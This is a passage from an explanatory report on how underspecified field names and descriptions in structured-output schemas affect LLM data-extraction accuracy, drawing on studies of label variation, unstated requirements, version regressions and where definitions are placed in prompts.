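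In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues for keeping the spread of answers. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Majority voting, a common practice, discards information about which items have several plausible answers. Plank asks dataset creators to publish each annotator's labels, and evaluators to compare a model's probabilities with the distribution of human answers instead of with one label.

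The sample_size field fits Plank's description, since 112 and 120 are both true of the same trial. But most extraction fields need the prescriptive approach, because a usable total requires every row to count the same thing. Suppose 70% of annotators chose the number analysed and 30% the number randomised. A model that gave the two values those probabilities would match the distribution of human answers perfectly, but if the pipeline sampled its answers from those probabilities, the column would mix two quantities.

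Recording the spread of answers makes more sense when human judgment is itself the subject, for example if a company wants to know how many readers would find a customer's complaint threatening. A single value would hide that number. Recording the spread may also suit a field like a paper's main limitation, where experts can reasonably pick different ones and no later calculation depends on a uniform choice. However, Röttger and colleagues point out that a representative spread for each item needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators. It also becomes hard to tell a real difference of opinion from a mistake once people are free to differ.

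Many reference datasets fall in between. Their annotators had some instructions but not enough to settle every case, and the published version keeps one value per field. Röttger and colleagues call this an "undesirable middle ground" because the data neither reflect one view consistently nor show the range of views. The 50-trial example above has this problem. Plank suggests publishing the individual labels. This would help even a prescriptive project, because a team that later chose a reading could see which values to revisit.

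### Accepting several answers

Another option is to keep the field open and change the scoring. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) did this for questions that people had typed into Google. The original dataset assumed one answer per question, but its annotators agreed on the answer only 49.2% of the time, largely because many questions were ambiguous. For example, "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" could refer to the London premiere on 4 November 2001 or the release in British cinemas on 16 November 2001.

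Min and colleagues had annotators search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions. More than half of the questions in their development and test sets had at least two answers. A model must return all the plausible answers, and its score is the F1 between its answers and the reference answers. Different names for the same answer, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan", count as one answer.

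The same idea can apply to extraction in a strict or a lenient form. The acceptable answers for the 120-patient trial are 104, 112 and 120. Under the strict rule, which expects all three, a model that returns only 120 has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. Under the lenient rule, which gives full credit for any acceptable value, it scores 1. The lenient rule suits a field that holds a single integer, and it penalizes a model for misreading the source but not for choosing one acceptable reading over another.

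The lenient score doesn't measure whether the model followed the intended reading. A model that switches between counting randomised and analysed patients from one trial to the next still gets full marks. The lenient score is therefore useful alongside the ordinary one but can't replace it. If 97% of a model's values are acceptable and 80% match the intended reading, most of the mismatches come from the choice of reading.

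AmbigQA partly addresses this by also requiring the model to rewrite the question to fit each answer. In an extraction table, this would mean storing "120 randomised" and "112 analysed" instead of bare numbers, and letting the user choose later. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposes asking the user which interpretation they meant. Stopping a pipeline to ask about each of 10,000 documents is impractical, but its developer could ask the user once per field.

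Building the sets is also hard. Two annotators working separately agreed at an F1 of only 60.8%, so a reviewer checked and combined their answers. In a sample of 50 checked questions, the researchers' answers agreed with the workers' at an F1 of 89.0%. If a set omits a defensible answer, that answer will again count as an error.

Evaluators can ask each annotator to mark all the options they consider reasonable, which avoids having to search for every answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this with making annotators choose one option. A forced choice loses information. If 70% of annotators pick 112 and 30% pick 120, they may disagree about what sample_size means, or they may all think both numbers are fine, with 70% picking 112, the analysed number, out of habit. The forced answers are identical in both cases,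 but in the second, marking 120 as wrong contradicts every annotator's judgment.

What counts as the intended answer can change which model looks best. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge they selected the usual way, by comparison with single labels, performed 34% worse than the one they selected when they allowed for several reasonable ratings. Rating toxicity is very different from extracting sample sizes, so the figure won't carry over, but the cause could be the same. A model may score best because it chooses among reasonable answers as the annotators did.

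### When people decide only after seeing the output

Asking the team what it wanted may not settle the intended answer, because people may not know what they want until they see what the model returns. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine professional developers who used a tool for checking language-model outputs. The task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed their criteria as they graded, and some went back to revise earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift.

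All the developers wanted no hashtags in the output, but they disagreed about what to do with "#Nike". One didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the hash sign. Both had the same automatic check, which only looked for the # character, so it would accept "Nike" even though only the second developer wanted it. A third developer was unsure whether to allow names from hashtags and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

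If intentions form in this way, comparing the output with an intended answer looks circular, because the output helped create the standard people judge it by. Shankar and colleagues also doubt that the criteria would settle even with more time. They compare the developers to judges in court, who keep refining what a rule means as new cases arrive.

This is a good objection to the view that the intended answer is fixed in the developer's head from the start. It is weaker if the intended answer is what the developer would accept on reflection, because looking at "#Nike" and deciding what to do with it is a kind of reflection. The decision then becomes a rule for all the tweets, including those the developer has already graded. Blaming the model for its earlier answer may be unfair, but the answer still needs correcting.

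A change of mind is not always an improvement. Two developers at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing that the model often included other words, they decided to accept outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. They may have realised that the strict rule didn't matter for their purpose, or they may have lowered their standards to suit the model. One way to tell is to ask whether they would have chosen the looser rule if the model had followed the strict one perfectly. For sample_size, the purpose of the table gives a firmer test, because a team that pools results has a reason to want the analysed number whatever the model returns.

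A team can also avoid the circularity in practice by settling its rules on one batch of documents, regrading that batch, and then measuring accuracy on a fresh batch without changing the rules. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which builds on the research into criteria drift, adds that criteria found case by case aren't enough, because they must combine into rules that cover every input. If the fresh batch contains a case the rules don't cover, the team has to make another decision and recheck the earlier values it affects.

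The evidence for criteria drift is limited. The sessions lasted 45 to 75 minutes, and only three of the nine developers returned to revise their criteria after a full round, so the study can't show whether criteria settle over weeks of use. Criteria for fields with a short list of candidates, such as the number randomised, treated or analysed, seem likely to settle sooner than criteria for judging whether an output is good. Until the criteria settle, an accuracy figure means little without the version of the rules the annotators used.

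## Which reading a model chooses when none is stated

Suppose a review team knows that it wants the number of patients analysed, but its schema contains only the name sample_size. Many developers would leave it at that. Yang and colleagues observe that people write prompts expecting the model to fill the gaps with common sense, as a human would. If models keep getting better at this, field descriptions should matter less every year. That conclusion depends on three premises:

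1. The field name, the document and general knowledge are enough to work out what the team meant.
2. More capable models work it out more often.
3. A model keeps to the same reading when the developer edits another part of the prompt or moves to a new version.

### What models do without being told

Yang and colleagues tested how often models meet unstated requirements. They used three writing tasks: explaining a piece of code, giving travel advice and describing a product for an online shop. For each task they collected 20 requirements from existing prompts, brainstorming and mistakes in earlier outputs. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, in rotation, so that the researchers could compare outputs from prompts that stated a requirement with outputs from prompts that left it out. Automatic validators (short programs or a language model) judged whether an output met a requirement, and a person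 who rechecked 1,095 of these judgments agreed with 95.6% of them.

Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which the researchers call guessing it.

| Kind of requirement | Guessed when unstated |
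|---|---|
| About format | 70.7% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| About content | 39.9% |
| About style | 32.0% |
| Applies only to some inputs (conditional) | 22.9% |
| Found through mistakes in earlier outputs | 21.5% |
| All | 41.1% |

The reasoning model, o3-mini, guessed 44.7%, about a fifth more than Llama, so capability seems to help. The other results are less encouraging for extraction. The models did best on format (70.7%, a rough figure because only five of the 60 requirements were about format), but a schema already controls format through types and permitted values. They did much worse on conditional requirements, which would include a rule for sample_size in trials that lost patients.

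A model's guess also depended on the rest of the prompt. Across prompts, accuracy on an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice the figure for stated ones. Some of this variation came from conflicting requirements. When Yang and colleagues excluded those, the standard deviation was 0.8% for stated requirements but still above 7% for unstated ones. If extraction works the same way, editing one field's description could change how a model interprets another field.

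These were generation tasks, in which the model writes its own text. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the models guessed only 25.1% of unstated requirements. Yang and colleagues say the results also hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which isn't recent either.

### Newer models

Models have improved much since then, but tests from 2026 still find that they do far worse when requirements are left unstated. *SynthDCB* (2026) gives models device-control tasks worded in eight styles. When the instructions left details implicit, the share of tasks that the Astra model completed at the first attempt fell by 36.3 percentage points, from about 81% to 45%. Its accuracy on individual device properties fell less, by 22.8 points, so it still got much of each task right. Some of the drop probably came from missing details that no model could have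 recovered.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) designed 205 phone-assistant scenarios to avoid that problem. Two experts checked that users generally share each unstated requirement and that the model could discover it by exploring a simulated environment. For example, someone who turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still need calls from emergency contacts to get through. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so the figure understates how well models handle ordinary requests. Stronger models have also come out since.

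Models usually guess what the user meant instead of asking. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a test in which researchers took factual questions and removed the words that identified the subject. Five models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the altered questions, and answered the rest. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, removing the subject changed 97 answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Asking is even harder in an extraction pipeline, because a model can't put a question in a required integer field.

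A model may also settle on the same reading in every run. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave three models programming tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, and sampled ten programs per task. On 50% to 73% of the tasks in one collection, all ten programs behaved identically. On 23% to 55%, the model settled on a single reading that failed the benchmark's tests. One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number, while the tests required the largest whole number. Few people would have guessed that requirement from the description, so it seems harsh to call the programs wrong.

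### Defaults that change between versions

A model's default reading of a field is a by-product of how a company trained that version, and the next version may have a different one. A developer who confirms that one version reads sample_size as the number analysed can't assume the next will too. A stable default would be useful even if nobody wrote it down, because developers would need to check it only once.

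Yang and colleagues compared three releases of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. After an update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of requirements when the prompt didn't state them, almost twice the rate when it did. With the same prompts, GPT-4o's August 2024 release was 48% less likely than its May release to produce skimmable text. A pipeline that switched versions halfway through 1,000 trials could fill the first half of the sample_size column with the number of patients randomised and the second half with the number analysed, and every record would still be valid under the schema.

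Model updates still cause regressions in 2026. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 test items 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted an item as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, 13.3% of the instruction-following items got reliably worse and 6.7% got reliably better. Almost all of the overall decline disappeared under a more lenient formatting check. The items stated their instructions explicitly, so the study shows that stated requirements can regress but doesn't test whether unstated ones still regress twice as often.

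A labelling task comes closer to extraction. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query, changing the model version but not the prompts. With a prompt that set out general criteria for relevance, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade on 55.8% of passages in one dataset, and GPT-5 Mini on 35.6%. With a prompt that graded each passage against a list of specific questions, the same update raised the match from 39.0% to 45.1%.

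Yu and colleagues name overly strict interpretations of the criteria as one cause of such losses. "Relevant" has several defensible cut-offs, and a newer model may choose a different one without being any worse at reading. A developer therefore can't assume that a better model will interpret an old prompt as its predecessor did. Some updates did help, though, and one Gemini series improved with every release.

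### Shared defaults and private conventions

A model is more likely to work out what a team meant by a field if most other people would have meant the same thing. Nearly everyone who adds a field called "country" to a table of trials wants to know where the trial took place, not where the drug's manufacturer is based. A capable model can learn this shared default from its training data. Other readings are conventions private to a team, such as whether it counts the patients analysed or the patients randomised.

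Imagine that two teams with different conventions send a model the same report, with 120 patients randomised and 112 analysed, and the same bare field name. The input is identical, so nothing in it shows which team is asking. If the model returns 112, it is right for one team and wrong for the other, and a more intelligent model would face the same problem. In general, if a model sees only the specification s and the document d, its accuracy averaged over all the teams that might have sent them has a ceiling:

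best possible accuracy = the largest share of teams that want the same value in V(s, d)

For country, 98% of teams might want the same reading. For sample_size, suppose that 60% of teams want the number analysed, 35% the number randomised and 5% the number who completed the trial. On reports where these three numbers differ, no model can do better than 60%. A better model may get closer to that limit, but it can't exceed it without more information about which number the team wants.

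That information doesn't have to be in the field description. If the schema also asks for the mean pain score and its standard deviation, the team probably plans to pool results, and 112 is more likely to be the right value. An AI agent with access to the team's protocol or its earlier tables might find the convention there. This is the strongest version of the argument that descriptions will matter less, but it holds only if somebody has written the convention down or left traces of it, and the model has access to them.

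*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) provides the best evidence from extraction itself. Models had to mark mentions of diseases and other biomedical terms in research abstracts, with the exact start, end and category of each. They worked first from a short instruction with the category names, and then with the guidelines written for the original human annotators. The table gives the F1 scores without and with the guidelines.

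| Dataset | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.40 → 0.63 | 0.31 → 0.55 |
| BC5CDR | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| BioRED | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.53 |

BC5CDR uses the ordinary categories "chemical" and "disease", and GPT-5 needed little help from the guidelines to apply them. NCBI Disease has its own categories, including specific diseases, classes of diseases and disease names that modify another word. Without the guidelines, GPT-5 scored far lower there, although it presumably knows as much about the diseases in one dataset as in the other. Kim and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to annotation conventions rather than missing knowledge. The number of categories may also contribute, though BioRED has several too and the guidelines raised GPT-5's score there by only 0.02. Even with the guidelines, GPT-5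 reached only 0.73 on NCBI Disease.

In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) had models sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories with invented names such as "tomil" and "varek", so the models had no shared defaults to rely on. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got 21% to 28% right without definitions, which is about chance, and 98% to 100% when the schema included definitions. This shows that even a very capable model can do no better than chance when a convention is completely private. Real field names are always more informative than these, and Lin notes that models scored near-perfectly on many tasks that were more intuitive because they had already inferred the categories.

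A dataset's private conventions can also conflict with a sensible reading. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (2026) describes a dataset of hospital discharge notes whose creators automatically labelled every sentence under the heading "Discharge instructions" as a patient instruction. A sentence there about taking a medicine often has only that label, so if a model correctly labels it as medication-related too, the scorer counts a false positive. A model without the dataset's documentation has no reason to omit the medication label. Dependence on unwritten conventions may also help explain why the three model families in Kosuri and colleagues' study had such similar scores.

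*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that the losses from underspecified prompts "can hardly be reduced without user knowledge". It presents a method for identifying what users need to state for a given kind of task. Prompts that followed the resulting guidelines improved performance by 15% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark.

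### The cost of stating everything

If models can't infer private conventions, the prompt can state every requirement, but Yang and colleagues found that models were less accurate when a prompt stated many requirements. The models met a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but with 19 requirements, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

Some requirements conflict, such as asking for an explanation that a beginner can follow and asking for a description of the error handling. About 11% of the pairs conflicted clearly, meaning that stating one requirement lowered accuracy on the other by more than 5%. But accuracy also fell on requirements that didn't obviously conflict with any other, such as "use analogies and examples", where GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 81.3%. Yang and colleagues think the models couldn't keep track of so many instructions.

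Their remedy is to choose which requirements to state. The method tries a combination of requirements, scores the outputs against all of them, including those left out of the prompt, and uses the scores to choose the next combination. With a budget of nine prompts, this raised Llama's accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by about 43%. A second method used the same scores to rewrite the prompt instead and raised accuracy by 5.8%. Two existing optimizers, which had no feedback on individual requirements, helped on two tasks and slightly hurt results on the third.

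Long prompts probably reduce accuracy less than they used to. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested models with a detailed, expert-written prompt for extracting calcium-binding measurements and their experimental conditions from 18 articles. GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of the values right, but the test didn't vary the number of rules, so it can't show how much a shorter prompt would have changed the result. Extra detail can still mislead models in other settings. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) identifies 47 programming problems on which several models did consistently better after researchers made the description vaguer or less complete.

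Omitting requirements that a model already follows by default is also risky, because unstated requirements are the most likely to break at the next update. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a full list of requirements, including those the prompt omits, and testing all of them whenever the prompt or the model changes. An extraction prompt can reasonably omit formatting rules that the schema already enforces. It should always state a rule that chooses between readings, even if the model currently follows it by default, because doing so takes only a few words.

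Developers first have to notice that a rule is missing, and reading a handful of outputs often won't reveal it. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many outputs someone must inspect to find a missing requirement with 95% probability:

N = log(1 − 0.95) / log(1 − p_relevant × p_violated × p_noticed)

The three probabilities are how often the requirement applies, how often the model violates it when it applies, and how often the reader notices the violation. Suppose 40% of trials lost patients, the model always returns the number randomised, and a reader who wants the number analysed notices the problem one time in four, because the source sentence seems to support the value. The product is 0.4 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.1, and the reader must check 29 reports. If only one trial in 20 lost patients, the reader would have to check 239.

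## How a field description reaches the model

A review team that wants the number of patients analysed can specify this by changing the field name, adding a field description or putting a rule in the prompt. The prompt is often split into a system prompt, which gives instructions that apply to every document, and a user prompt, which contains the document. The model reads all of this, and the instructions may conflict.

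### What the model reads

A field description can change a model's answer only if the provider puts the schema into the model's input. Constrained decoding ignores descriptions, because its grammar needs only the field names, types and permitted values. Software that checks a record against a schema ignores them too, and programmers often treat them as notes for colleagues. According to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, a manual page for developers, the model uses both the name and the description of each field, and the schema counts towards the limit on input length. OpenAI also trains its models to understand complicated schemas.

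A field name reaches the model twice, first in the schema and again when the model writes it into the record just before the value. The probability of each value is therefore

p(value | input, record so far, field name)

where the bar means "given", and the input includes the prompt, the document and the description.

In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) tested how much a field's name matters, using seven small open-weight models. The models solved maths problems and returned two fields, one for the working and one for the answer. Le changed the first field's name from "steps" to a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step. The new name appeared in the schema described in the prompt, the schema enforced by the decoder, or both. The table shows the percentage of school maths problems in a test set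 that each of two models answered correctly.

| Model | Neither | Decoder only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 | 48.5 | 63.5 | 68.5 |

On a harder set of problems, most of the differences could be due to chance. Maths also differs greatly from extraction, and much larger models may be less sensitive to names. But the "decoder only" column resembles a common mistake, renaming a field in the schema but not in the prompt. This mismatch helped one model and hurt the other, so its effect is hard to predict.

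A field's list of permitted values can override its description. Suppose the country field allows only "Brazil", "Germany", "Portugal" and "Other", but the developer writes in the description that the model should answer "Multiple" for a trial in two countries. The decoder blocks "Multiple", so the model has to pick one of the four listed values. The developer needs to add "Multiple" to the list as well as explain it in the description.

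### The same definitions in different places

Lin began with a classification task that had definitions in the schema, where a model kept putting short keyword inputs into a category meant for full questions. Rewriting the definition didn't help, but moving the same text to the system prompt did. Other developers had also complained that models sometimes ignored schema descriptions, although OpenAI's examples used a description to state when a field should be null.

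Lin's experiment with invented category names showed that models need definitions when a convention is private, but it mainly tested where those definitions should go. It used 48 workplace messages, 12 in each of four categories. Messages in the first category give a conclusion and then a reason, such as "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load." Messages in the other categories give the reason first, give no reason, or leave the conclusion unstated. The model had only one field to fill.

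Lin moved the same definitions between the schema description, the system prompt and the user prompt. Lin tested six models, four of them both with and without reasoning (a setting that lets a model work through a problem before it answers). This made ten configurations, and Lin ran each condition five times. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Its last two columns come from follow-up tests, one with wrong definitions in the schema and one with an extra field for reasoning.

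| Configuration | Schema | System prompt | User prompt | Correct system prompt, wrong schema | Schema with reasoning field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 74.6 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0 | 91.3 | 68.3 | 93.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 | – |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75.8 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 77.5 |
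| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 78.3 | 65.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 81.7 | 83.3 | 78.8 | 63.8 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 100 | 96.3 | 93.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning | 97.9 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 94.2 | – |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did clearly better with the definitions in the system prompt than in the schema. For the other eight configurations, the two placements gave results within two percentage points of each other, and the strongest models were at or near 100% with either. The system prompt therefore looks like a safe default, as Lin concludes.

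GPT-4.1's gap of 12.5 points is a difference of six messages out of 48. The gap was stable across the five runs, but every run used the same messages, so another set could give a noticeably different gap. Extraction schemas also usually have many fields, and placement had no reliable effect in Lin's further trials with several fields. A team with 40 fields would have little reason to move all its descriptions based on this experiment.

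The gap may also be disappearing, since newer models have come out. But Lin points out that it appeared in capable models with reasoning switched off, which is how many companies save money on large labelling and extraction jobs.

### When the prompt and the schema disagree

Suppose a team copies its schema from an earlier review, where the description of sample_size is "number of participants randomised". Someone then writes a system prompt telling the model to return the number analysed. Each instruction is clear, but they conflict, so the model can follow only one.

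Lin created this kind of conflict by leaving the correct definitions in the system prompt and shuffling them in the schema so that every label had another label's definition. Accuracy fell, which shows that the models didn't treat the descriptions as mere documentation. GPT-5.5 dropped from 100% to 73%, and switching on reasoning barely helped. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 52.5% to 7%, below the 25% or so expected from random guessing, so it must have been following the wrong definitions much of the time.

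Wrong definitions in the schema hardly changed the results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which makes sense because these models had made less use of schema definitions. GPT-5.5 is more worrying for developers. It scored 100% whether the definitions were in the prompt or the schema, so an ordinary test would not reveal that an outdated description could override a correct prompt.

Real conflicts are usually milder than this one. A developer might update one definition and forget another, or word a rule slightly differently in two places. Lin didn't test partial conflicts, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of the effect a single outdated description would have.

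A team can prevent conflicting definitions by keeping each one in a single file and having the software copy it wherever the model needs it. The team can also test which instruction its model follows when definitions conflict. Lin's version of this test takes 96 calls, 48 with consistent definitions and 48 with conflicting ones. For sample_size, a team could put "number randomised" in the system prompt and "number analysed" in the schema, then run the model on a few dozen reports where the two numbers differ to see which definition it usually follows.

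### A reasoning field before the answer

A larger improvement came from changing the schema itself. Lin kept the definitions in the schema and added a required text field for reasoning before the label. In the wisdom-tooth trial, a record with such a field might look like this:

```json
{
  "sample_size_reasoning": "240 randomised, 218 in the main analysis. The field asks for the number analysed.",
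  "sample_size": 218
}
```

Adding the reasoning field raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points in the five configurations that had room to improve. All five scored higher with it than with the definitions in the system prompt. GPT-4.1, for example, reached 97.9%, compared with 89.6%.

Field order matters because a model writes its record from beginning to end, so text after the label can only justify it, not influence it. Developers can't always assume that the model will follow the order in their schema. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced that the API now keeps the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models. But Google Cloud describes an alphabetical default outside its Python software, with required fields first. Under that rule, "label" would come before "reasoning", so the reasoning couldn't influence the label. Google Cloud's manual offers a separate setting,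 propertyOrdering, to specify the order.

It's less clear why the extra field works so well. Lin suggests that it makes the model use the definitions more fully. But there was no test of a reasoning field with the definitions in the system prompt, so the benefit may come just from writing out the reasoning, wherever the definitions are. Built-in reasoning took GPT-5.4 from 80% to 100% without any extra field, but it didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which improved only when the schema required written reasoning.

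A reasoning step is probably much less useful for an underspecified field. Lin's definitions specified which category was right, and the reasoning field helped the model apply them. If sample_size has no description, the model can list 240, 231 and 218 in its reasoning but still has to guess which one the team wants. A reviewer who reads the list might at least notice that several values could fit the field.

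### Names that already suggest a reading

Lin's placement test needed invented labels. If the labels had been descriptive, such as "conclusion first" and "reason first", a model could have sorted many messages correctly without reading the definitions, and moving the definitions would have had little visible effect. Invented labels still need checking, because GPT-4.1 scored 45.8% without any definitions, well above the 25% expected from chance. In the run that Lin inspected, the model used only two of the four labels, which happened to suit many of the messages.

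A model learns meanings for real field names in training, and these can conflict with a field's description. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, measured how strong this conflict can be. They used three collections of political texts with human labels: American protest reports, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. They kept the real category names but swapped the definitions, so that a name like "rally" came with the definition of another category. A model that followed the definitions would switch its labels to match them.

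The models mostly didn't follow the exchanged definitions. The table shows how often Mistral-7B followed them and how often it gave the original label, averaged over ten different exchanges.

| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Protests | 10.8% | 55.8% |
| Political violence | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| Manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% |

The remaining answers matched neither or weren't valid labels. In a smaller test with a single exchange, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, also kept the original label more often than it followed the new definition.

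These models are much weaker than the ones Lin tested, and current models may follow definitions more faithfully. The exchange was also extreme, since few teams would give "rally" the definition of something else. As Mishra and colleagues acknowledge, their test doesn't show how models respond when a definition moves the boundary of a category. A description that says "number of participants analysed" narrows the meaning of sample_size without contradicting it, so models should follow it more readily. The finding is more relevant if a team reuses a field called participants_randomised for the number analysed and changes only its description, which is riskier than renaming the field.

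A model can also follow the examples in a prompt instead of the field description. In another test, Mishra and colleagues added similar texts with their labels to the prompt. When every definition had changed but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral's F1 under the new definitions was about 0.02, compared with 0.49 to 0.70 when the examples' labels matched the new definitions. A team that changes a description from "randomised" to "analysed" should therefore check whether any of its examples still show the number randomised.

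### What the makers advise

Companies give conflicting advice about how much description a field needs. LlamaIndex recommends descriptive names and detailed descriptions, with formatting instructions and examples where useful. OpenAI recommends clear names for all fields and descriptions for the important ones, and suggests testing different structures. Affinda, which sells document-extraction software, tells developers to skip any description that only repeats the name, such as "The date when the invoice was issued" for a field called "Invoice date".

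Affinda suggests that if you can write a description without looking at a document or thinking of a particular mistake, you probably don't need it. This test would rightly remove "Number of participants in the study" from sample_size. But an experienced reviewer could write "number analysed, not randomised" without opening a report, and that description would be worth having. Affinda makes an exception for ambiguous field names, but this helps only developers who have noticed the ambiguity.

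Affinda also advises fixing the name before adding a description, since "Invoice due date" is better than "Date" with an explanation. It then lists eight jobs for a description. Several of them help choose between readings:

- naming a similar value that the model should not return
- stating where the value begins and ends
- allowing an empty answer
- saying which source to try first and which to use if that fails
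- stating how many values to expect

The other jobs mostly help the model find or recognise the value, for example by quoting the label printed next to it or giving an example of a correct and an incorrect answer. Applied to the wisdom-tooth trial, this advice might produce the following field:

```json
"participants_analysed": {
  "type": ["integer", "null"],
  "description": "Participants in the main-outcome analysis, all groups combined. Do not return the number randomised. Use null if not stated."
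}
```

The field's name already rules out 240. The description makes this explicit, specifies the outcome and the total, and includes an instruction for when the number is missing. The type must allow null for the model to follow that instruction.

Affinda recommends one or two sentences per field, partly because the model processes every word again for every document. With 50 fields, 40-word descriptions and 10,000 documents, the model would process 20 million words of descriptions. Long descriptions also tend to collect exceptions that contradict one another, so Affinda suggests rereading the old text whenever someone adds a sentence. It says its advice comes from reviewing descriptions in real projects, but it gives no measurements, so other evidence is needed to show whether longer descriptions produce better answers.

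The companies also disagree about where definitions belong. Google Cloud tells developers to improve the schema descriptions first and to discuss the schema in the prompt only if necessary, warning that repeating the schema there can make the output worse. SubQ's *Structured outputs*, a manual page from another model provider, instead says that "the schema sets shape; the system prompt sets meaning." Databricks provides both an optional description for each field and a separate space of up to 20,000 characters for instructions about the whole task.

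Each approach could be right for different models. SubQ's advice would have suited GPT-4.1 in Lin's experiment, while most of the other configurations did about equally well either way. Lin tested no Gemini models, so the results don't show whether Google's advice about its own products is right.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tools. LlamaIndex's extraction tool has no separate settings for formats or default values, so LlamaIndex suggests describing them in words or fixing them afterwards. Affinda has formatting options and validation rules, and warns that descriptions don't reliably format or validate values.

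### The format of the definitions

Definitions can also reach the model in different formats. Balasubramanian, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports*, used models to extract 51 features, such as tumour size and grade, from breast cancer reports. They first gave the models a data dictionary, which defined each feature and its permitted values, as a CSV file (a plain-text table with commas between the cells). The models often mixed up the definitions and format rules of different features, especially when extracting many at once. The models handled the dictionary much better after the team rewrote it as JSON Schema, the standard format for schemas like the ones above.

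One likely reason is that JSON Schema keeps each description next to its field and labels every part. In a CSV file, the column headings appear only at the top, so a model reading the fiftieth row has to work out which cell is the description and which is the permitted range. But the team noticed the difference during development and published no measured comparison. They also refined the descriptions and divided the features into 13 groups, so the final accuracy of 96.1% for GPT-4o can't be credited to the format.

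Lin also tried writing the definitions in the system prompt as JSON instead of prose. GPT-5.4 without reasoning fell from 91.3% to 78.8%, about the same as its 80.0% with the definitions in the schema. GPT-4.1 fell from 89.6% to 82.9%, about half as much as it fell when the definitions were in the schema. Lin considers formatting a minor effect, and it was for the other eight configurations. But for the two models that did worse with schema descriptions, the JSON format may explain much of the drop.

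The two findings are compatible. With 51 features, a model must match each definition to the right field, and JSON Schema makes those matches clear. That isn't a problem when there is only one field, and prose may be easier for some models to follow. A team whose model seems to ignore a description could try moving it from the schema to the system prompt as prose. Keeping it in both places would risk the two versions becoming inconsistent.

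## Whether fuller descriptions bring answers closer to the intended ones

Companies that sell extraction tools disagree about how much to write for each field, and they give no measurements to support their advice. Researchers have tested this by giving a model the same documents once with a brief specification and once with a fuller one, then scoring both sets of answers against the same reference. The effect of the fuller specification ranged from small losses to a gain of almost 0.5 in F1.

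### Three versions of one field

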